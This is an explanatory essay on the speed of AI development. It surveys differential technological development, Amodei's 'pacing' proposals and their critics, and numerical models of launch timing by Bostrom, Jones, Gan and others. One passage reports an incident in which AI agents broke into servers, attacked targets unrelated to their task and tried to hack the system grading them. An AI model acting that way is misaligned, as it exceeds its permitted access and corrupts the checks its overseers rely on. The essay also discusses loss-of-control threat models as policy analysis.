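"Progress" also covers both building more of what people already understand, such as houses, railways and power lines, and pushing AI or synthetic biology beyond anything that exists. If a city allows twice as many flats, rents will probably fall and traffic may get worse, and planners can estimate both effects. A company that trains a frontier model, meaning one at the limit of current AI capabilities, has to test it to find out what it can do. A person can therefore want governments to approve housing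 in weeks and frontier models much more slowly. The two kinds of progress do overlap. Cars began as a quicker way to travel but also changed courtship, because they let young couples get away from their neighbours.

### Changing the order

If technologies differ, a society can try to change the order in which they arrive. Nick Bostrom named this idea differential technological development in a 2002 paper on existential risk. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon later extended the idea from inventions to knowledge in general. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), they wanted research on making AI safe to outpace research on making it more capable.

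Suppose that in ten years a dangerous technology will let a small group design a new plague. In fourteen years a protective technology will be able to stop any plague by detecting outbreaks early and cleaning the air in public buildings. Each year between the two carries a 5% chance of catastrophe.

| Policy | Dangerous technology arrives | Protective technology arrives | Years exposed | Chance of catastrophe |
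|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Year 10 | Year 14 | 4 | 19% |
| Everything goes a quarter faster | Year 8 | Year 11.2 | 3.2 | 15% |
| Everything goes a fifth slower | Year 12.5 | Year 17.5 | 5 | 23% |
| The protective technology comes two years earlier | Year 10 | Year 12 | 2 | 10% |
| The dangerous technology also comes two years later | Year 12 | Year 12 | 0 | 0% |

Speeding everything up is slightly safer here than slowing everything down, because it shortens the gap between the two technologies. Neither helps as much as developing the protective technology sooner. But the figure for slowing down assumes that people waste the extra time. If they used it to agree on inspections that halved the annual risk, the chance of catastrophe over the five exposed years would be about 12%.

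Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned the idea into a programme in November 2023, a month after Andreessen published his manifesto. He called it "d/acc", for defensive acceleration. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but wanted people to favour inventions that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, air filters and software that is hard to break into. He argued that people can be safe without a powerful ruler to protect them when defence is easy. His example was Switzerland, whose mountains have helped it stay independent.

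Buterin's version needs less central control than Bostrom's because it mostly involves building things rather than restricting them. But it works only if a defence is possible and ready in time, and nobody has one against superintelligence. In 2025 Buterin also suggested having the ability to cut the world's available computing power by at least 90% for a year or two in an emergency.

Many technologies are protective and dangerous at once, which is one difficulty for both versions. In the 1920s the gases in household refrigerators could poison a family, and Thomas Midgley helped to develop chlorofluorocarbons as a safe replacement. Anyone trying to speed up protective technologies in 1930 would have welcomed them. Half a century later they turned out to be destroying the ozone layer, and many of their replacements are powerful greenhouse gases.

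Software raises the same problem more quickly. A program that finds security flaws can help a bank repair its systems or help a thief break into them. Who gets it first matters most, so its maker might give it to banks and hospitals a few months before anyone else. This is a decision about access, and people who disagree about how fast AI should advance could still support it.

Steering technology also takes foresight and power that perhaps nobody has. The Center on Long-Term Risk concedes that competition and power politics will determine much of the future. It is also unsure whether some apparent improvements would do more good than harm. Better forecasting, for example, would help governments respond to new dangers but would also speed up technology. And if only thoughtful people slow down to think, they will leave decisions about what to build to people who haven't.

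Steering technology can be worthwhile even when it is done imperfectly. For half a century governments have paid for vaccines and banned biological weapons, although they could predict very little of what biologists would discover. They only had to recognise an extreme case, such as an anthrax bomb. Even so, the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban for years, and a general-purpose AI model is much harder to classify than such a weapon.

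### A chart with two axes

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) replaces the line with a chart. The vertical axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society. The horizontal axis shows how seriously they take "downstream bottlenecks", the obstacles that can delay or prevent a capable model from changing society, such as regulations, professional norms and the time organisations need to change how they work.

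The chart's top left corner contains technological determinists, who expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues place many AI chief executives there, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slower improvement in AI models as the main way to keep people safe. People at opposite ends of the line from fast to slow therefore share this corner. The bottom right corner contains people who treat existing professions, organisations and laws as fixed, and insist that technology fit around them.

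Kapoor and his colleagues put themselves at the top right, where they think there are too few people. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier described AI as "normal technology", like electricity. Factory owners who bought electric motors gained little until they redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. By "normal", Kapoor and Narayanan mean that the pace of AI's impact will depend more on human and organisational change than on the capability of the models, even if that impact is large.

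Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. A determinist says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and someone at the bottom right answers that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds new drugs. Suppose that finding a drug takes five years and testing it takes eight. If AI cuts discovery to six months, the total falls from 13 years to 8.5, and even instant discovery would leave eight. Kapoor and colleagues accept this reasoning but complain that people usually stop there. They want to ask whether testing could be faster, for instance by simulating some of it on a computer, and how to reform the regulators. With these numbers, halving the length of trials would save four years, nearly as much as the faster discovery, without requiring a more capable AI model.

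They also think that protecting the status quo for its own sake blocks real improvements, and cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. This example is less convincing because some of the resistance comes from people who drive for a living. A truck driver who expects to lose his job has a reason to object even if he accepts the safety statistics. The chart doesn't distinguish him from someone who simply dislikes change.

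The chart has a more general weakness. Both axes measure how seriously people take something, so the corner where its creators placed themselves is bound to look the wisest. A campaigner against superintelligence may have thought hard about bottlenecks and concluded that they won't stop a machine that can persuade officials, earn money and run its own experiments. She would say she disagrees with the chart's creators about the facts.

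"Determinism" is also not a fair name for everyone at the top left. Kapoor and his colleagues link to an essay by Dario Amodei for the view that AI will compress a century of progress into a few years, but that essay discusses clinical trials and other limits at length. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that how people build and govern AI can make it much more or much less dangerous.

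Evidence can help settle how tight the bottlenecks are, a question that Narayanan and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra discuss in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* The question may be too vague for a yes-or-no forecast, but people with different worldviews can still list what they each expect to see and check later who was right. Amodei says that AI's help in building new AI has made progress "drastically faster" since the summer of 2026, but when Kapoor and his colleagues asked AI agents to do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Both could be right if AI has become very good at the parts of research that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, and is still poor at deciding what to investigate.

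### Three predictions about AI

In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sort experts into three groups by their predictions on two questions. The first is whether AI will become so powerful that whoever controls it could overwhelm everyone else. People who say no hold the "replacement doctrine", which is that AI will take over much human work but leave a recognisable economy. People who say yes are divided by the second question, whether AI's makers will be able to control it. The "dominance doctrine" is that they will, and that the first country to build superintelligence could disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. The "extinction doctrine" is that they won't, and that humanity will die out or permanently lose power.

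The dominance doctrine relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. If that made research twelve times faster, a three-month lead would equal three years of research at today's pace. But a rival on the same path would still reach the same point three months later, so the lead is decisive only if the leader can use it to stop the rival before then.

The table applies both schemes to four positions.

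| Position | Corner of the chart | Doctrine | Preferred speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| America must build superintelligence before China does | Top left | Dominance | Faster |
| Nobody should build superintelligence | Top left | Extinction | Slower |
| Society should reform its institutions to make good use of AI (Kapoor and colleagues) | Top right | Replacement | Depends on the use |
| AI should not give legal advice | Bottom right | Usually replacement | Slower adoption |

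The doctrines separate the first two positions and mostly group the last two, while the chart does the reverse. The word "transformative" also causes confusion, because Kapoor and his colleagues call AI transformative, yet Amadori and colleagues would presumably assign them to the doctrine that AI does not fundamentally reshape civilisation.

Amadori and his co-authors, including Andrea Miotti, who heads a group that campaigns against superintelligence, admit that the doctrines they describe overlap and that many experts hedge. For example, they quote Amodei under the dominance doctrine, for the idea that a temporary lead in AI could become a durable one, but he also warns about losing control of AI.

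Someone's doctrine doesn't tell us which policy they want, either. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that AI companies should stop even if their rivals carry on. Scott Alexander also fears extinction, but he wrote an essay against stopping unilaterally. Häggström counts Buterin, who coined "defensive acceleration", among the essay's critics, which puts Buterin on the side of stopping.

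### Wanting advanced AI and a slower frontier

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September 2026, is hard to place at either end of the line from fast to slow. Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But he also writes that companies must slow the pace at which they make models more capable.

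Amodei gives two reasons. One is recursive self-improvement, which he thinks could advance AI faster than people can learn to understand and control it. The other is the incident in which OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers, attacked targets unrelated to their task, and tried to hack the system grading them. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

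His plan has three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly an employee's access. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He stresses that pacing means taking enough time to make each model safe, not halting. The evaluators would confirm that companies had done so.

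Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. Studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In the plague example, too, whether slowing down helped depended on whether people could use the time well. Of the three claims that make someone progressive about technology, Amodei accepts that AI will be good if people build it carefully, but denies that it should come as quickly as possible. He also wants governments to be able to block models that pose an unacceptable risk, which shifts some of the burden of proof to the companies.

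Amodei's sequel, published on 30 November, proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a significantly more capable model. During that time the company could not use the model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes pacing from a pause. A pause halts progress and lets it resume later, perhaps in worse conditions. Pacing means choosing a speed, which could go up again when security improves. Leicht complains that nobody knows what pacing involves in practice, so supporters can promise benefits that would never arrive and opponents can attack proposals nobody has made.

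In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor check the figures, and then move much of that power away from making models more capable. In their illustration, a company cuts the share it uses for such research from 64% to 19%, while raising the share that serves customers from 19% to 51% and the share for other research, including safety, from 4% to 11%. Customers would have more than two and a half times as much computing power while the frontier advanced more slowly. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They doubt that a year would be enough, and would use it to negotiate something more lasting.

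An accelerationist might support pacing too. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, adapts a military saying: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The saying means that people who rush lose more time to mistakes than they save. Suppose one company improves its models by ten units a month until an accident in the eighth month shuts it down for the rest of the year. A more careful rival that improves its models by seven units a month finishes the year ahead, 84 units to 80.

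Nuclear power is a partial precedent. American regulators approved no new reactors between 1978 and 2012, partly because of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. But costs were already rising and orders falling before the accident. The saying also gives an accelerationist no reason to slow down if taking care would cause more delay than accidents would. In the example, a rival that managed only six units a month would finish behind, with 72.

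Some people think AI progress would be smoother if it were fast. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists this among the common objections to slowing down. If researchers hold back while factories keep making chips, computing power may accumulate, and progress could jump when the research resumes. Whether slower development is smooth therefore depends partly on whether chip production slows too.

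"Fast" and "slow" also mean different things to people with different forecasts. Mowshowitz points out in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the speed opponents of pacing have in mind is extremely fast by historical standards but "not all that fast". Suppose Ines expects AI to bring twenty years' worth of progress in the next ten years and wants nothing to slow it down. Karl expects a hundred years' worth and wants to halve the speed. Karl would still get fifty years' worth, far more than Ines is hoping for, yet she would count as the accelerationist in a debate.

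### Too slow, too fast, or in the wrong hands

A line from fast to slow leaves out whose AI slows down. Amodei's opponents who favored going faster mostly cited competition with China. Two days after Amodei's first essay, President Trump telephoned the chip-maker Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience that China would be happiest if America slowed down. Huang agreed. This is a serious objection to a slowdown by America alone, but a weaker one to Amodei's plan, which includes an agreement with China and continued limits on American chip exports.

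Others doubted his motives. *五个男人的一台“AI末日”戏* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares and could profit from a reputation for safety. It casts equal doubt on the other side, since Huang sells the chips and Trump had elections to think about. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the call for pacing may be sincere but thinks it would also serve the leading companies' strategic interests. If nearly everyone in the argument has something to gain, looking at their interests is little help in deciding who is right.

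Karpf's objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) has little to do with speed. He believes Amodei is sincere, but he doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government put them there and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who earned a fifth as much as the employees at the next desk would eventually apply to join them. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron. Amodei's sequel partly answers him by calling for a law that requires every frontier company to admit evaluators, but the evaluators' pay and independence would remain a problem.

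Critics who want slower progress think Amodei's measures would provide far too little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing. He has modelled how much time Amodei's measures would provide, and stresses that the results are very uncertain.

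| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic is also postponing the training of its next model by six weeks. Lifland estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research will continue in the meantime. The postponement is three times as long as the 14-day wait but may therefore achieve much less.

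Häggström compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. The driver is going 90 kilometres an hour and proposes slowing to 50, when he ought to stop. After reading the sequel, Häggström changed the 50 to 85.

In this comparison, the driver's safe speed depends on how far he can see. A car doing 90 km/h needs about 70 metres to stop, and one doing 50 needs about 28. If the driver can see only one metre, both speeds are reckless, but if he can see 40 metres, slowing to 50 would let him stop in time. Better methods for detecting a model's capabilities and goals would be like thinning the fog. So Häggström and Amodei disagree partly about how well anyone can detect the dangers, and people can work on improving detection however fast AI develops. Häggström could fairly answer that the driver should stop until the fog has cleared.

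### When the question is sooner or later

Some decisions are still about speed. A company with the chips, data and staff to train a stronger model can start now or wait. It can add evaluators, share the profits and give hospitals early access, but those choices don't settle when to begin.

Changing the order in which technologies arrive is also less useful when the same technology is both protective and dangerous. A model that can design a vaccine may also be able to help someone design a virus. Its makers can release it for vaccine design without waiting if they can reliably block its use for designing viruses. Otherwise, they have to delay both uses or accept both. Patients like Amodei's father might die during a delay, and economists have modeled how long a wait would be justified despite such deaths.

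## How fast should AI be built, when the trade-off is put in numbers?

People who say that AI should speed up or slow down rely on several guesses and moral choices, usually without stating them. These include how likely AI is to kill everyone, how much longer people would live if it didn't, how quickly research makes it safer, and whether people who aren't born yet count. Philosophers and economists have built models in which each of these is a separate number. The models show which numbers matter most, so two people who disagree can find out where. But nobody knows most of the numbers, so the models can't settle how fast to build AI.

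### A bet on a longer life

The results of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) surprised many readers, because Nick Bostrom had done as much as anyone to spread the fear of superintelligence. He compares building it to risky heart surgery on a patient who will certainly die without the operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die too unless medicine improves enormously.

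His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it:

1. People alive today have about 40 years left on average.
2. Suppose that superintelligence, if it goes well, cures ageing, so that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years.
3. If it goes badly, which has probability x, everyone dies at once.
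4. Launching therefore gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives them 40.
5. Launching gives more if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general formula allows for differences in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate with it, and let q₀ and q₁ be how good a year of life is in each case. Launching is the better bet if

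x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

With death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400 and equal quality of life, the limit is again 97%. If life became twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6%.

These limits depend on a very large gain in lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, people would have 60 years instead of 40, and the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

These figures also depend on giving a year of life in the distant future the same weight as this year. Suppose a person gives each year 3% less weight than the year before. An average of 40 more years is then worth about 18 of today's years, and an average of 1,400 is worth about 33. This change alone lowers the limit from 97% to 44%.

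### How long to wait

In Bostrom's next model, waiting makes the launch safer, as when a patient waits for a better surgeon. Safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, and Bostrom looks for the launch date that gives people alive today the most years of life on average.

Suppose that research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year and that the risk has fallen to 18.6%. Another year of research would cut it by about two percentage points. But one person in 40 would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived a launch and lived for centuries. That loss, about 2% of the population, offsets the gain from research, so waiting stops being worthwhile at 18.6%, whatever the initial risk. If the risk began at 50%, reaching that point takes a little over nine years.

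The table gives the best waiting time for several starting risks. The figures in brackets include the 3% discount.

| Risk of launching today | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | Research removes 10% a year | Research removes 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None (none) | 8 months (2.6 years) | 2.6 years (2.6 years) |
| 50% | None (29 years) | 9.4 years (11.3 years) | 3.9 years (3.9 years) |
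| 80% | 14 years (76 years) | 13.8 years (15.8 years) | 4.6 years (4.6 years) |

Without the discount, very slow safety research is often a reason to launch sooner. If research reduces the risk by 1% a year, waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk is still 69%, because people would die of old age faster than researchers could make the launch safer.

Bostrom's waiting times are probably too short even on his own terms. He assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which would be right if the young were as likely to die as the old. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.76% of the world's population a year, since most people alive today will die decades from now. At that death rate, if research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 6%. From a starting risk of 50%, that takes around 20 years instead of nine, or somewhat less once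 we allow for today's population growing older.

Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once a finished system exists, because researchers can then study it directly. In one scenario, the system is ready in five years, and research removes 5% of the risk a year until then. For about four months after that, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year, then at 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. With the discount, and with life after a successful launch twice as good as now, a 50% risk today would justify a pause of 1.3 years once the system is ready. Bostrom summarizes this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning fast development followed by a slower launch.

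If ordinary medicine cured ageing just as the system became ready, the best pause in the same scenario would lengthen to 6.3 years, because people would no longer be dying of ageing in the meantime. A person who wants to delay superintelligence therefore has a good reason to support research on ageing.

When developers don't know how dangerous a system is, they do better to decide in advance how they will respond to test results than to set a launch date. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario it shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, because good results let developers launch early.

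### What Bostrom's calculation leaves out

Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and make people refuse a later one that would help. It might move the work to armies or to less careful countries, or harden into a permanent ban. He is most comfortable with a leading company using up its own lead by pausing, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up.

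Bostrom also recognises that the best launch date differs from person to person. An 85-year-old with a failing heart has little to lose from an early launch, while her healthy granddaughter could wait thirty years for a safer one. He thinks giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour launching sooner, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accepts that the possible gains are real but is appalled by Bostrom's paper. He objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, after years of stressing the importance of future generations, and that calling the paper a mere exercise doesn't excuse publishing it at such a time. He also thinks Bostrom ignores what people want. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000.

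He may be right about how people would answer, but someone with 40 years left who refused to take a 1% risk of death in exchange for centuries more life would be valuing those centuries at less than five months of ordinary life. Few people think extra time is worth so little. More likely, they distrust the offer or mind that everyone else would die too. The second reason is a serious problem for Bostrom, because in his calculation he counts extinction only as eight billion separate deaths.

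Häggström's strongest objection is that most people would have no say in a launch, whereas a heart patient can refuse an operation. He thinks requiring every person on Earth to consent would amount to a ban, but a solid majority of the world's population should agree before a launch. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent in his paper.

If future generations count, the answer changes much more. Humanity's survival then matters most, and the main danger of waiting is that something else, such as an engineered plague, destroys humanity first. Binder (2021) examines this trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. Suppose that all other threats together carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and that research again removes 10% of AI's remaining risk each year. Waiting is then worthwhile until AI's risk falls to about 1%, which takes nearly 40 years if it starts at 50%.

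If the other threats carried a risk of 0.5% a year, the stopping point would be about 4.5%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* argues more generally that delay tends to reduce the total risk if AI is dangerous compared with everything else, and to increase it otherwise.

Even people who aren't longtermists could favor a longer delay if they care a little about humanity's future. In one of Bostrom's examples, the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting 20 years instead of nine would then reduce the average remaining life of people now alive from about 910 years to 813, but it would also cut the risk from 19% to 6%.

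### Riches or years

The economist Charles Jones starts from economic growth, rather than from the longer lives behind Bostrom's results. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he imagines a planner who can use AI to make the economy grow by 10% a year, but each year of use carries a small chance that AI kills everyone. The planner has to decide when to stop using it.

Jones's 2023 working paper uses an estimate that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, the expected loss is 1% of six years' consumption, or about 6% of one year's. The gain is larger, so a planner weighing the two would continue. At a 2% risk, the expected loss would be 12%, and the planner would never start.

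As people get richer, each extra dollar is worth less to them, so they value a year of life at more dollars. The planner stops when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss from a 1% risk then equals the gain from growth. How soon this happens depends on γ (gamma), the number economists use to describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. The planner runs the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times as rich, and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. The planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer, and accepts about a 4% chance of extinction.

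In a second model, humanity faces the risk only once, when it adopts the AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking if the alternative is ordinary growth of 2% a year. The last column also assumes that AI halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100.

| Value of γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and doubles lifespans |
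|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth hardly raises the acceptable risk, because wellbeing then has a ceiling and the average American is already fairly close to it. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more, because an extra year of life doesn't lose value as a person gets richer.

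*Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model*, an online forum post, puts the measured value of γ at around 1.5. With that value, Jones's formula gives a limit of about 10% for growth alone and about 34% if lifespans double. An accelerationist who promises abundance therefore has a much weaker case than one who promises cures, at least among people who are already comfortable.

The trade-off is different for people who consume less. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only two and a half times her own annual consumption. A 2% yearly risk would be as bad for her as losing 5% of her consumption, and she would gain 10%. She would therefore want to continue when the average American would want to stop.

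Jones also finds that caring more about the future doesn't always favour caution. If AI brings only wealth, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk, since there is more to lose. But if AI doubles the lifespans of all future people too, the gain grows along with the loss, and with very little discounting the acceptable risk rises above 90%. This seems to conflict with Binder's result because Binder's decision-maker can wait until AI is safer and then have the benefits, while Jones's planner must take the gamble or give up the benefits for ever.

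Jones admits that it might be best to wait while safety improves. He also points out that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and counting it that way would lower all his limits.

### Risk per year and risk per advance

Whether slowing down makes people safer depends on where the danger comes from. Bostrom's 2014 book distinguished "state" risk, which builds up for as long as the world remains in a dangerous condition, from "step" risk, which comes from moving to a new condition. Falling rocks are a state risk for someone camping under a cliff, because each night adds to the danger. Jumping across a crevasse is a step risk, and resting for a week beforehand doesn't make the gap narrower.

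Suppose that AI has to pass through ten levels of capability. Each year spent at any level carries a 1% risk (the state risk), and each move to the next level carries another 1% (the step risk), however long the move takes. At one level a year, each kind of risk totals roughly 10%. At two levels a year, the state risk falls to about 5%, and at half a level a year it rises to nearly 20%. The step risk stays the same in both cases.

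The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, use this distinction in their paper *Existential Risk and Growth*. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) describes it as one between risk that builds up with time and risk that builds up with progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster growth usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, because it shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology and makes people richer, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. They allow for exceptions if governments fail to act or if speed itself adds to the danger.

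This is one of the best accelerationist arguments, because it doesn't assume that technology is safe. But its second half depends on having enough time. Rich countries took decades to begin spending heavily on clean air. If AI went from automating programming to surpassing every expert within two years, people might have the money for safety long before they had laws, inspectors or useful research to spend it on.

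In a 2024 essay on the value of advancing progress, the philosopher Toby Ord asks what humanity gains if all progress happens a year earlier. Suppose life improves every year until humanity ends. If an asteroid will end humanity on a fixed date, people skip one year at today's standard of living and gain a year at the much higher standard of the final years. But if humanity will end because of something it invents, the end also comes a year earlier, so people lose a year at today's standard and gain nothing.

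Ord thinks the usual case for speeding up progress in general is much weaker than it looks, because nobody knows how humanity will end. He prefers differential technological development to speeding everything up. His argument doesn't support slowing everything down either. Delaying all progress by a year would give humanity an extra year if a technology is going to destroy it, but would lose humanity a better year if an asteroid is going to destroy it.

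### A speed limit that follows the evidence

In all these models, a single decision-maker chooses how fast to build AI. In practice, companies choose, and they often know more about their systems than any regulator does. They may also care less about harm to other people, or expect an unusually large share of the profits.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, ask what a regulator should do about such a company. They distinguish two ways to find out whether a technology is dangerous. People learn by doing when they use it more widely or make it more powerful, but they may not be able to reverse the expansion if it proves dangerous. They learn by waiting when harms take time to appear, as with lead in petrol, but waiting delays the benefits.

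Koh and Sanguanmoo's answer is an adaptive speed limit, which works as follows:

1. The regulator asks how far she would expand the technology this year if she ran the company herself, given what she knows.
2. She forbids the company to go further than that, but lets it go as slowly as it likes without any tax or penalty.
3. The next year she sets a new limit, using whatever people have learned by doing and by waiting.

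Suppose a regulator lets a company offer a new AI system to up to a million people this year. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, it will probably offer the system to all million, and the outcome for society is the same as if the regulator had chosen the number herself. If the company has alarming test results that she hasn't seen, it may stop at 100,000. A company that cares too little about harm would hold back only if the results were quite bad, so its restraint benefits everyone else too.

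The regulator therefore never does worse than if she ran the company herself. No policy can guarantee more, because the company might know nothing that she doesn't. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this holds however the company learns, and however much it discounts harm or overvalues success. They also prove that, among the policies with this guarantee, the adaptive limit is the only one she would never have reason to abandon halfway.

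The guarantee can delay benefits, because the company can't exceed the limit even if it privately knows that its system is safe. A policy that usually did better might occasionally do much worse. The model also assumes that there is only one company and that the regulator can always enforce her limit. A rival abroad that ignored the limit could take away most of the protection.

The result still helps in judging actual proposals. Dario Amodei's proposed waiting period after each new model would be adaptive only if bad results could lengthen it and good ones could shorten it. An "if-then" version of pacing from IFP, a Washington think tank, comes closer to being adaptive. Under it, companies would move resources away from automated AI research only if that research crossed a threshold of severe risk that experts had set in advance.

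### A ceiling on risk and a deadline

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has proposed several ways to slow down American AI companies. As Gan summarises them, there are four:

- The companies pause all work on more capable models for a time and use their computing power to serve customers.
- They must spend at least a fixed share of their computing power on customers and on published safety research, for instance 70% and 25%.
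- They may use only older models to do AI research, for instance models that are nine months behind their best.
- Independent assessors estimate the danger each company creates, and the government caps it.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* calls a cap on each company's risk its best guess at the ideal system, though it would take longer to prepare. Its example is a limit of "less than 1% existential risk per month" for each company. This is less strict than it sounds, because three companies that each stayed just under the limit for a year would together create a risk of about 30%.

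Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether a government could promise both to cap risk and to limit delay. His starting point, borrowed from the AI Futures Project, is that at full speed AI takes 18 months to go from automating programming to surpassing the top human experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of it in that time.

Gan first converts this probability into a hazard because hazards, unlike probabilities, can be added up over time. Two periods that each carry a 75% risk can't carry a 150% risk together. If the total hazard over a period is H, the chance of getting through it safely is e^(−H). A 75% risk leaves a 25% chance of safety, so e^(−H) = 0.25, and H = ln 4, or about 1.386. Halving the hazard to 0.693 would still leave a 50% risk. Reducing the risk to 8% requires a hazard of about 0.083, a seventeenth of the original.

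The government in his model promises that the combined hazard from the three leading companies will never exceed about 5% a month. It also promises that no advance will come more than 12 months late, because a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up. Without any safety research, the final model's hazard would be 57 times the cap, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times to meet the cap. Even if they used all the computing power, each halving would take 2.9 months, and they would need at least 17 months in total.

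They have 30 months in total, and whether that is enough depends on how productive safety research is. If each month of research achieved less than 57% of what Gan assumes, no policy could keep both promises.

He then designs a policy that can keep them if research is at least 69% as productive as he assumes. For a year, the companies use all their computing power for safety research, and then they follow their original development schedule a year late. Since their computing power has quadrupled by then, development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. At 69%, the risk of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI over five years.

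The 13% loss is an average over five years, and customers get nothing for the first 30 months. The average loss is small only because AI is so much better and more plentiful in the second half of the period. Gan also assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months throughout, although companies with no customers for two and a half years would struggle to pay for it. If research is as productive as he assumes, customers lose only 4.1% in a gentler version, in which companies spend seven and a half months on safety research before they resume development.

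Gan stresses that these numbers are a scenario, not estimates. The productivity figure comes from the AI Futures Project's guess that strict regulation would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treats that regulation as equivalent to a year's pause and calculates that a month of ordinary safety research must then remove 8.3% of all later risk. No one has measured such an effect. He also cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk were between 5% and 10%, far below 75%.

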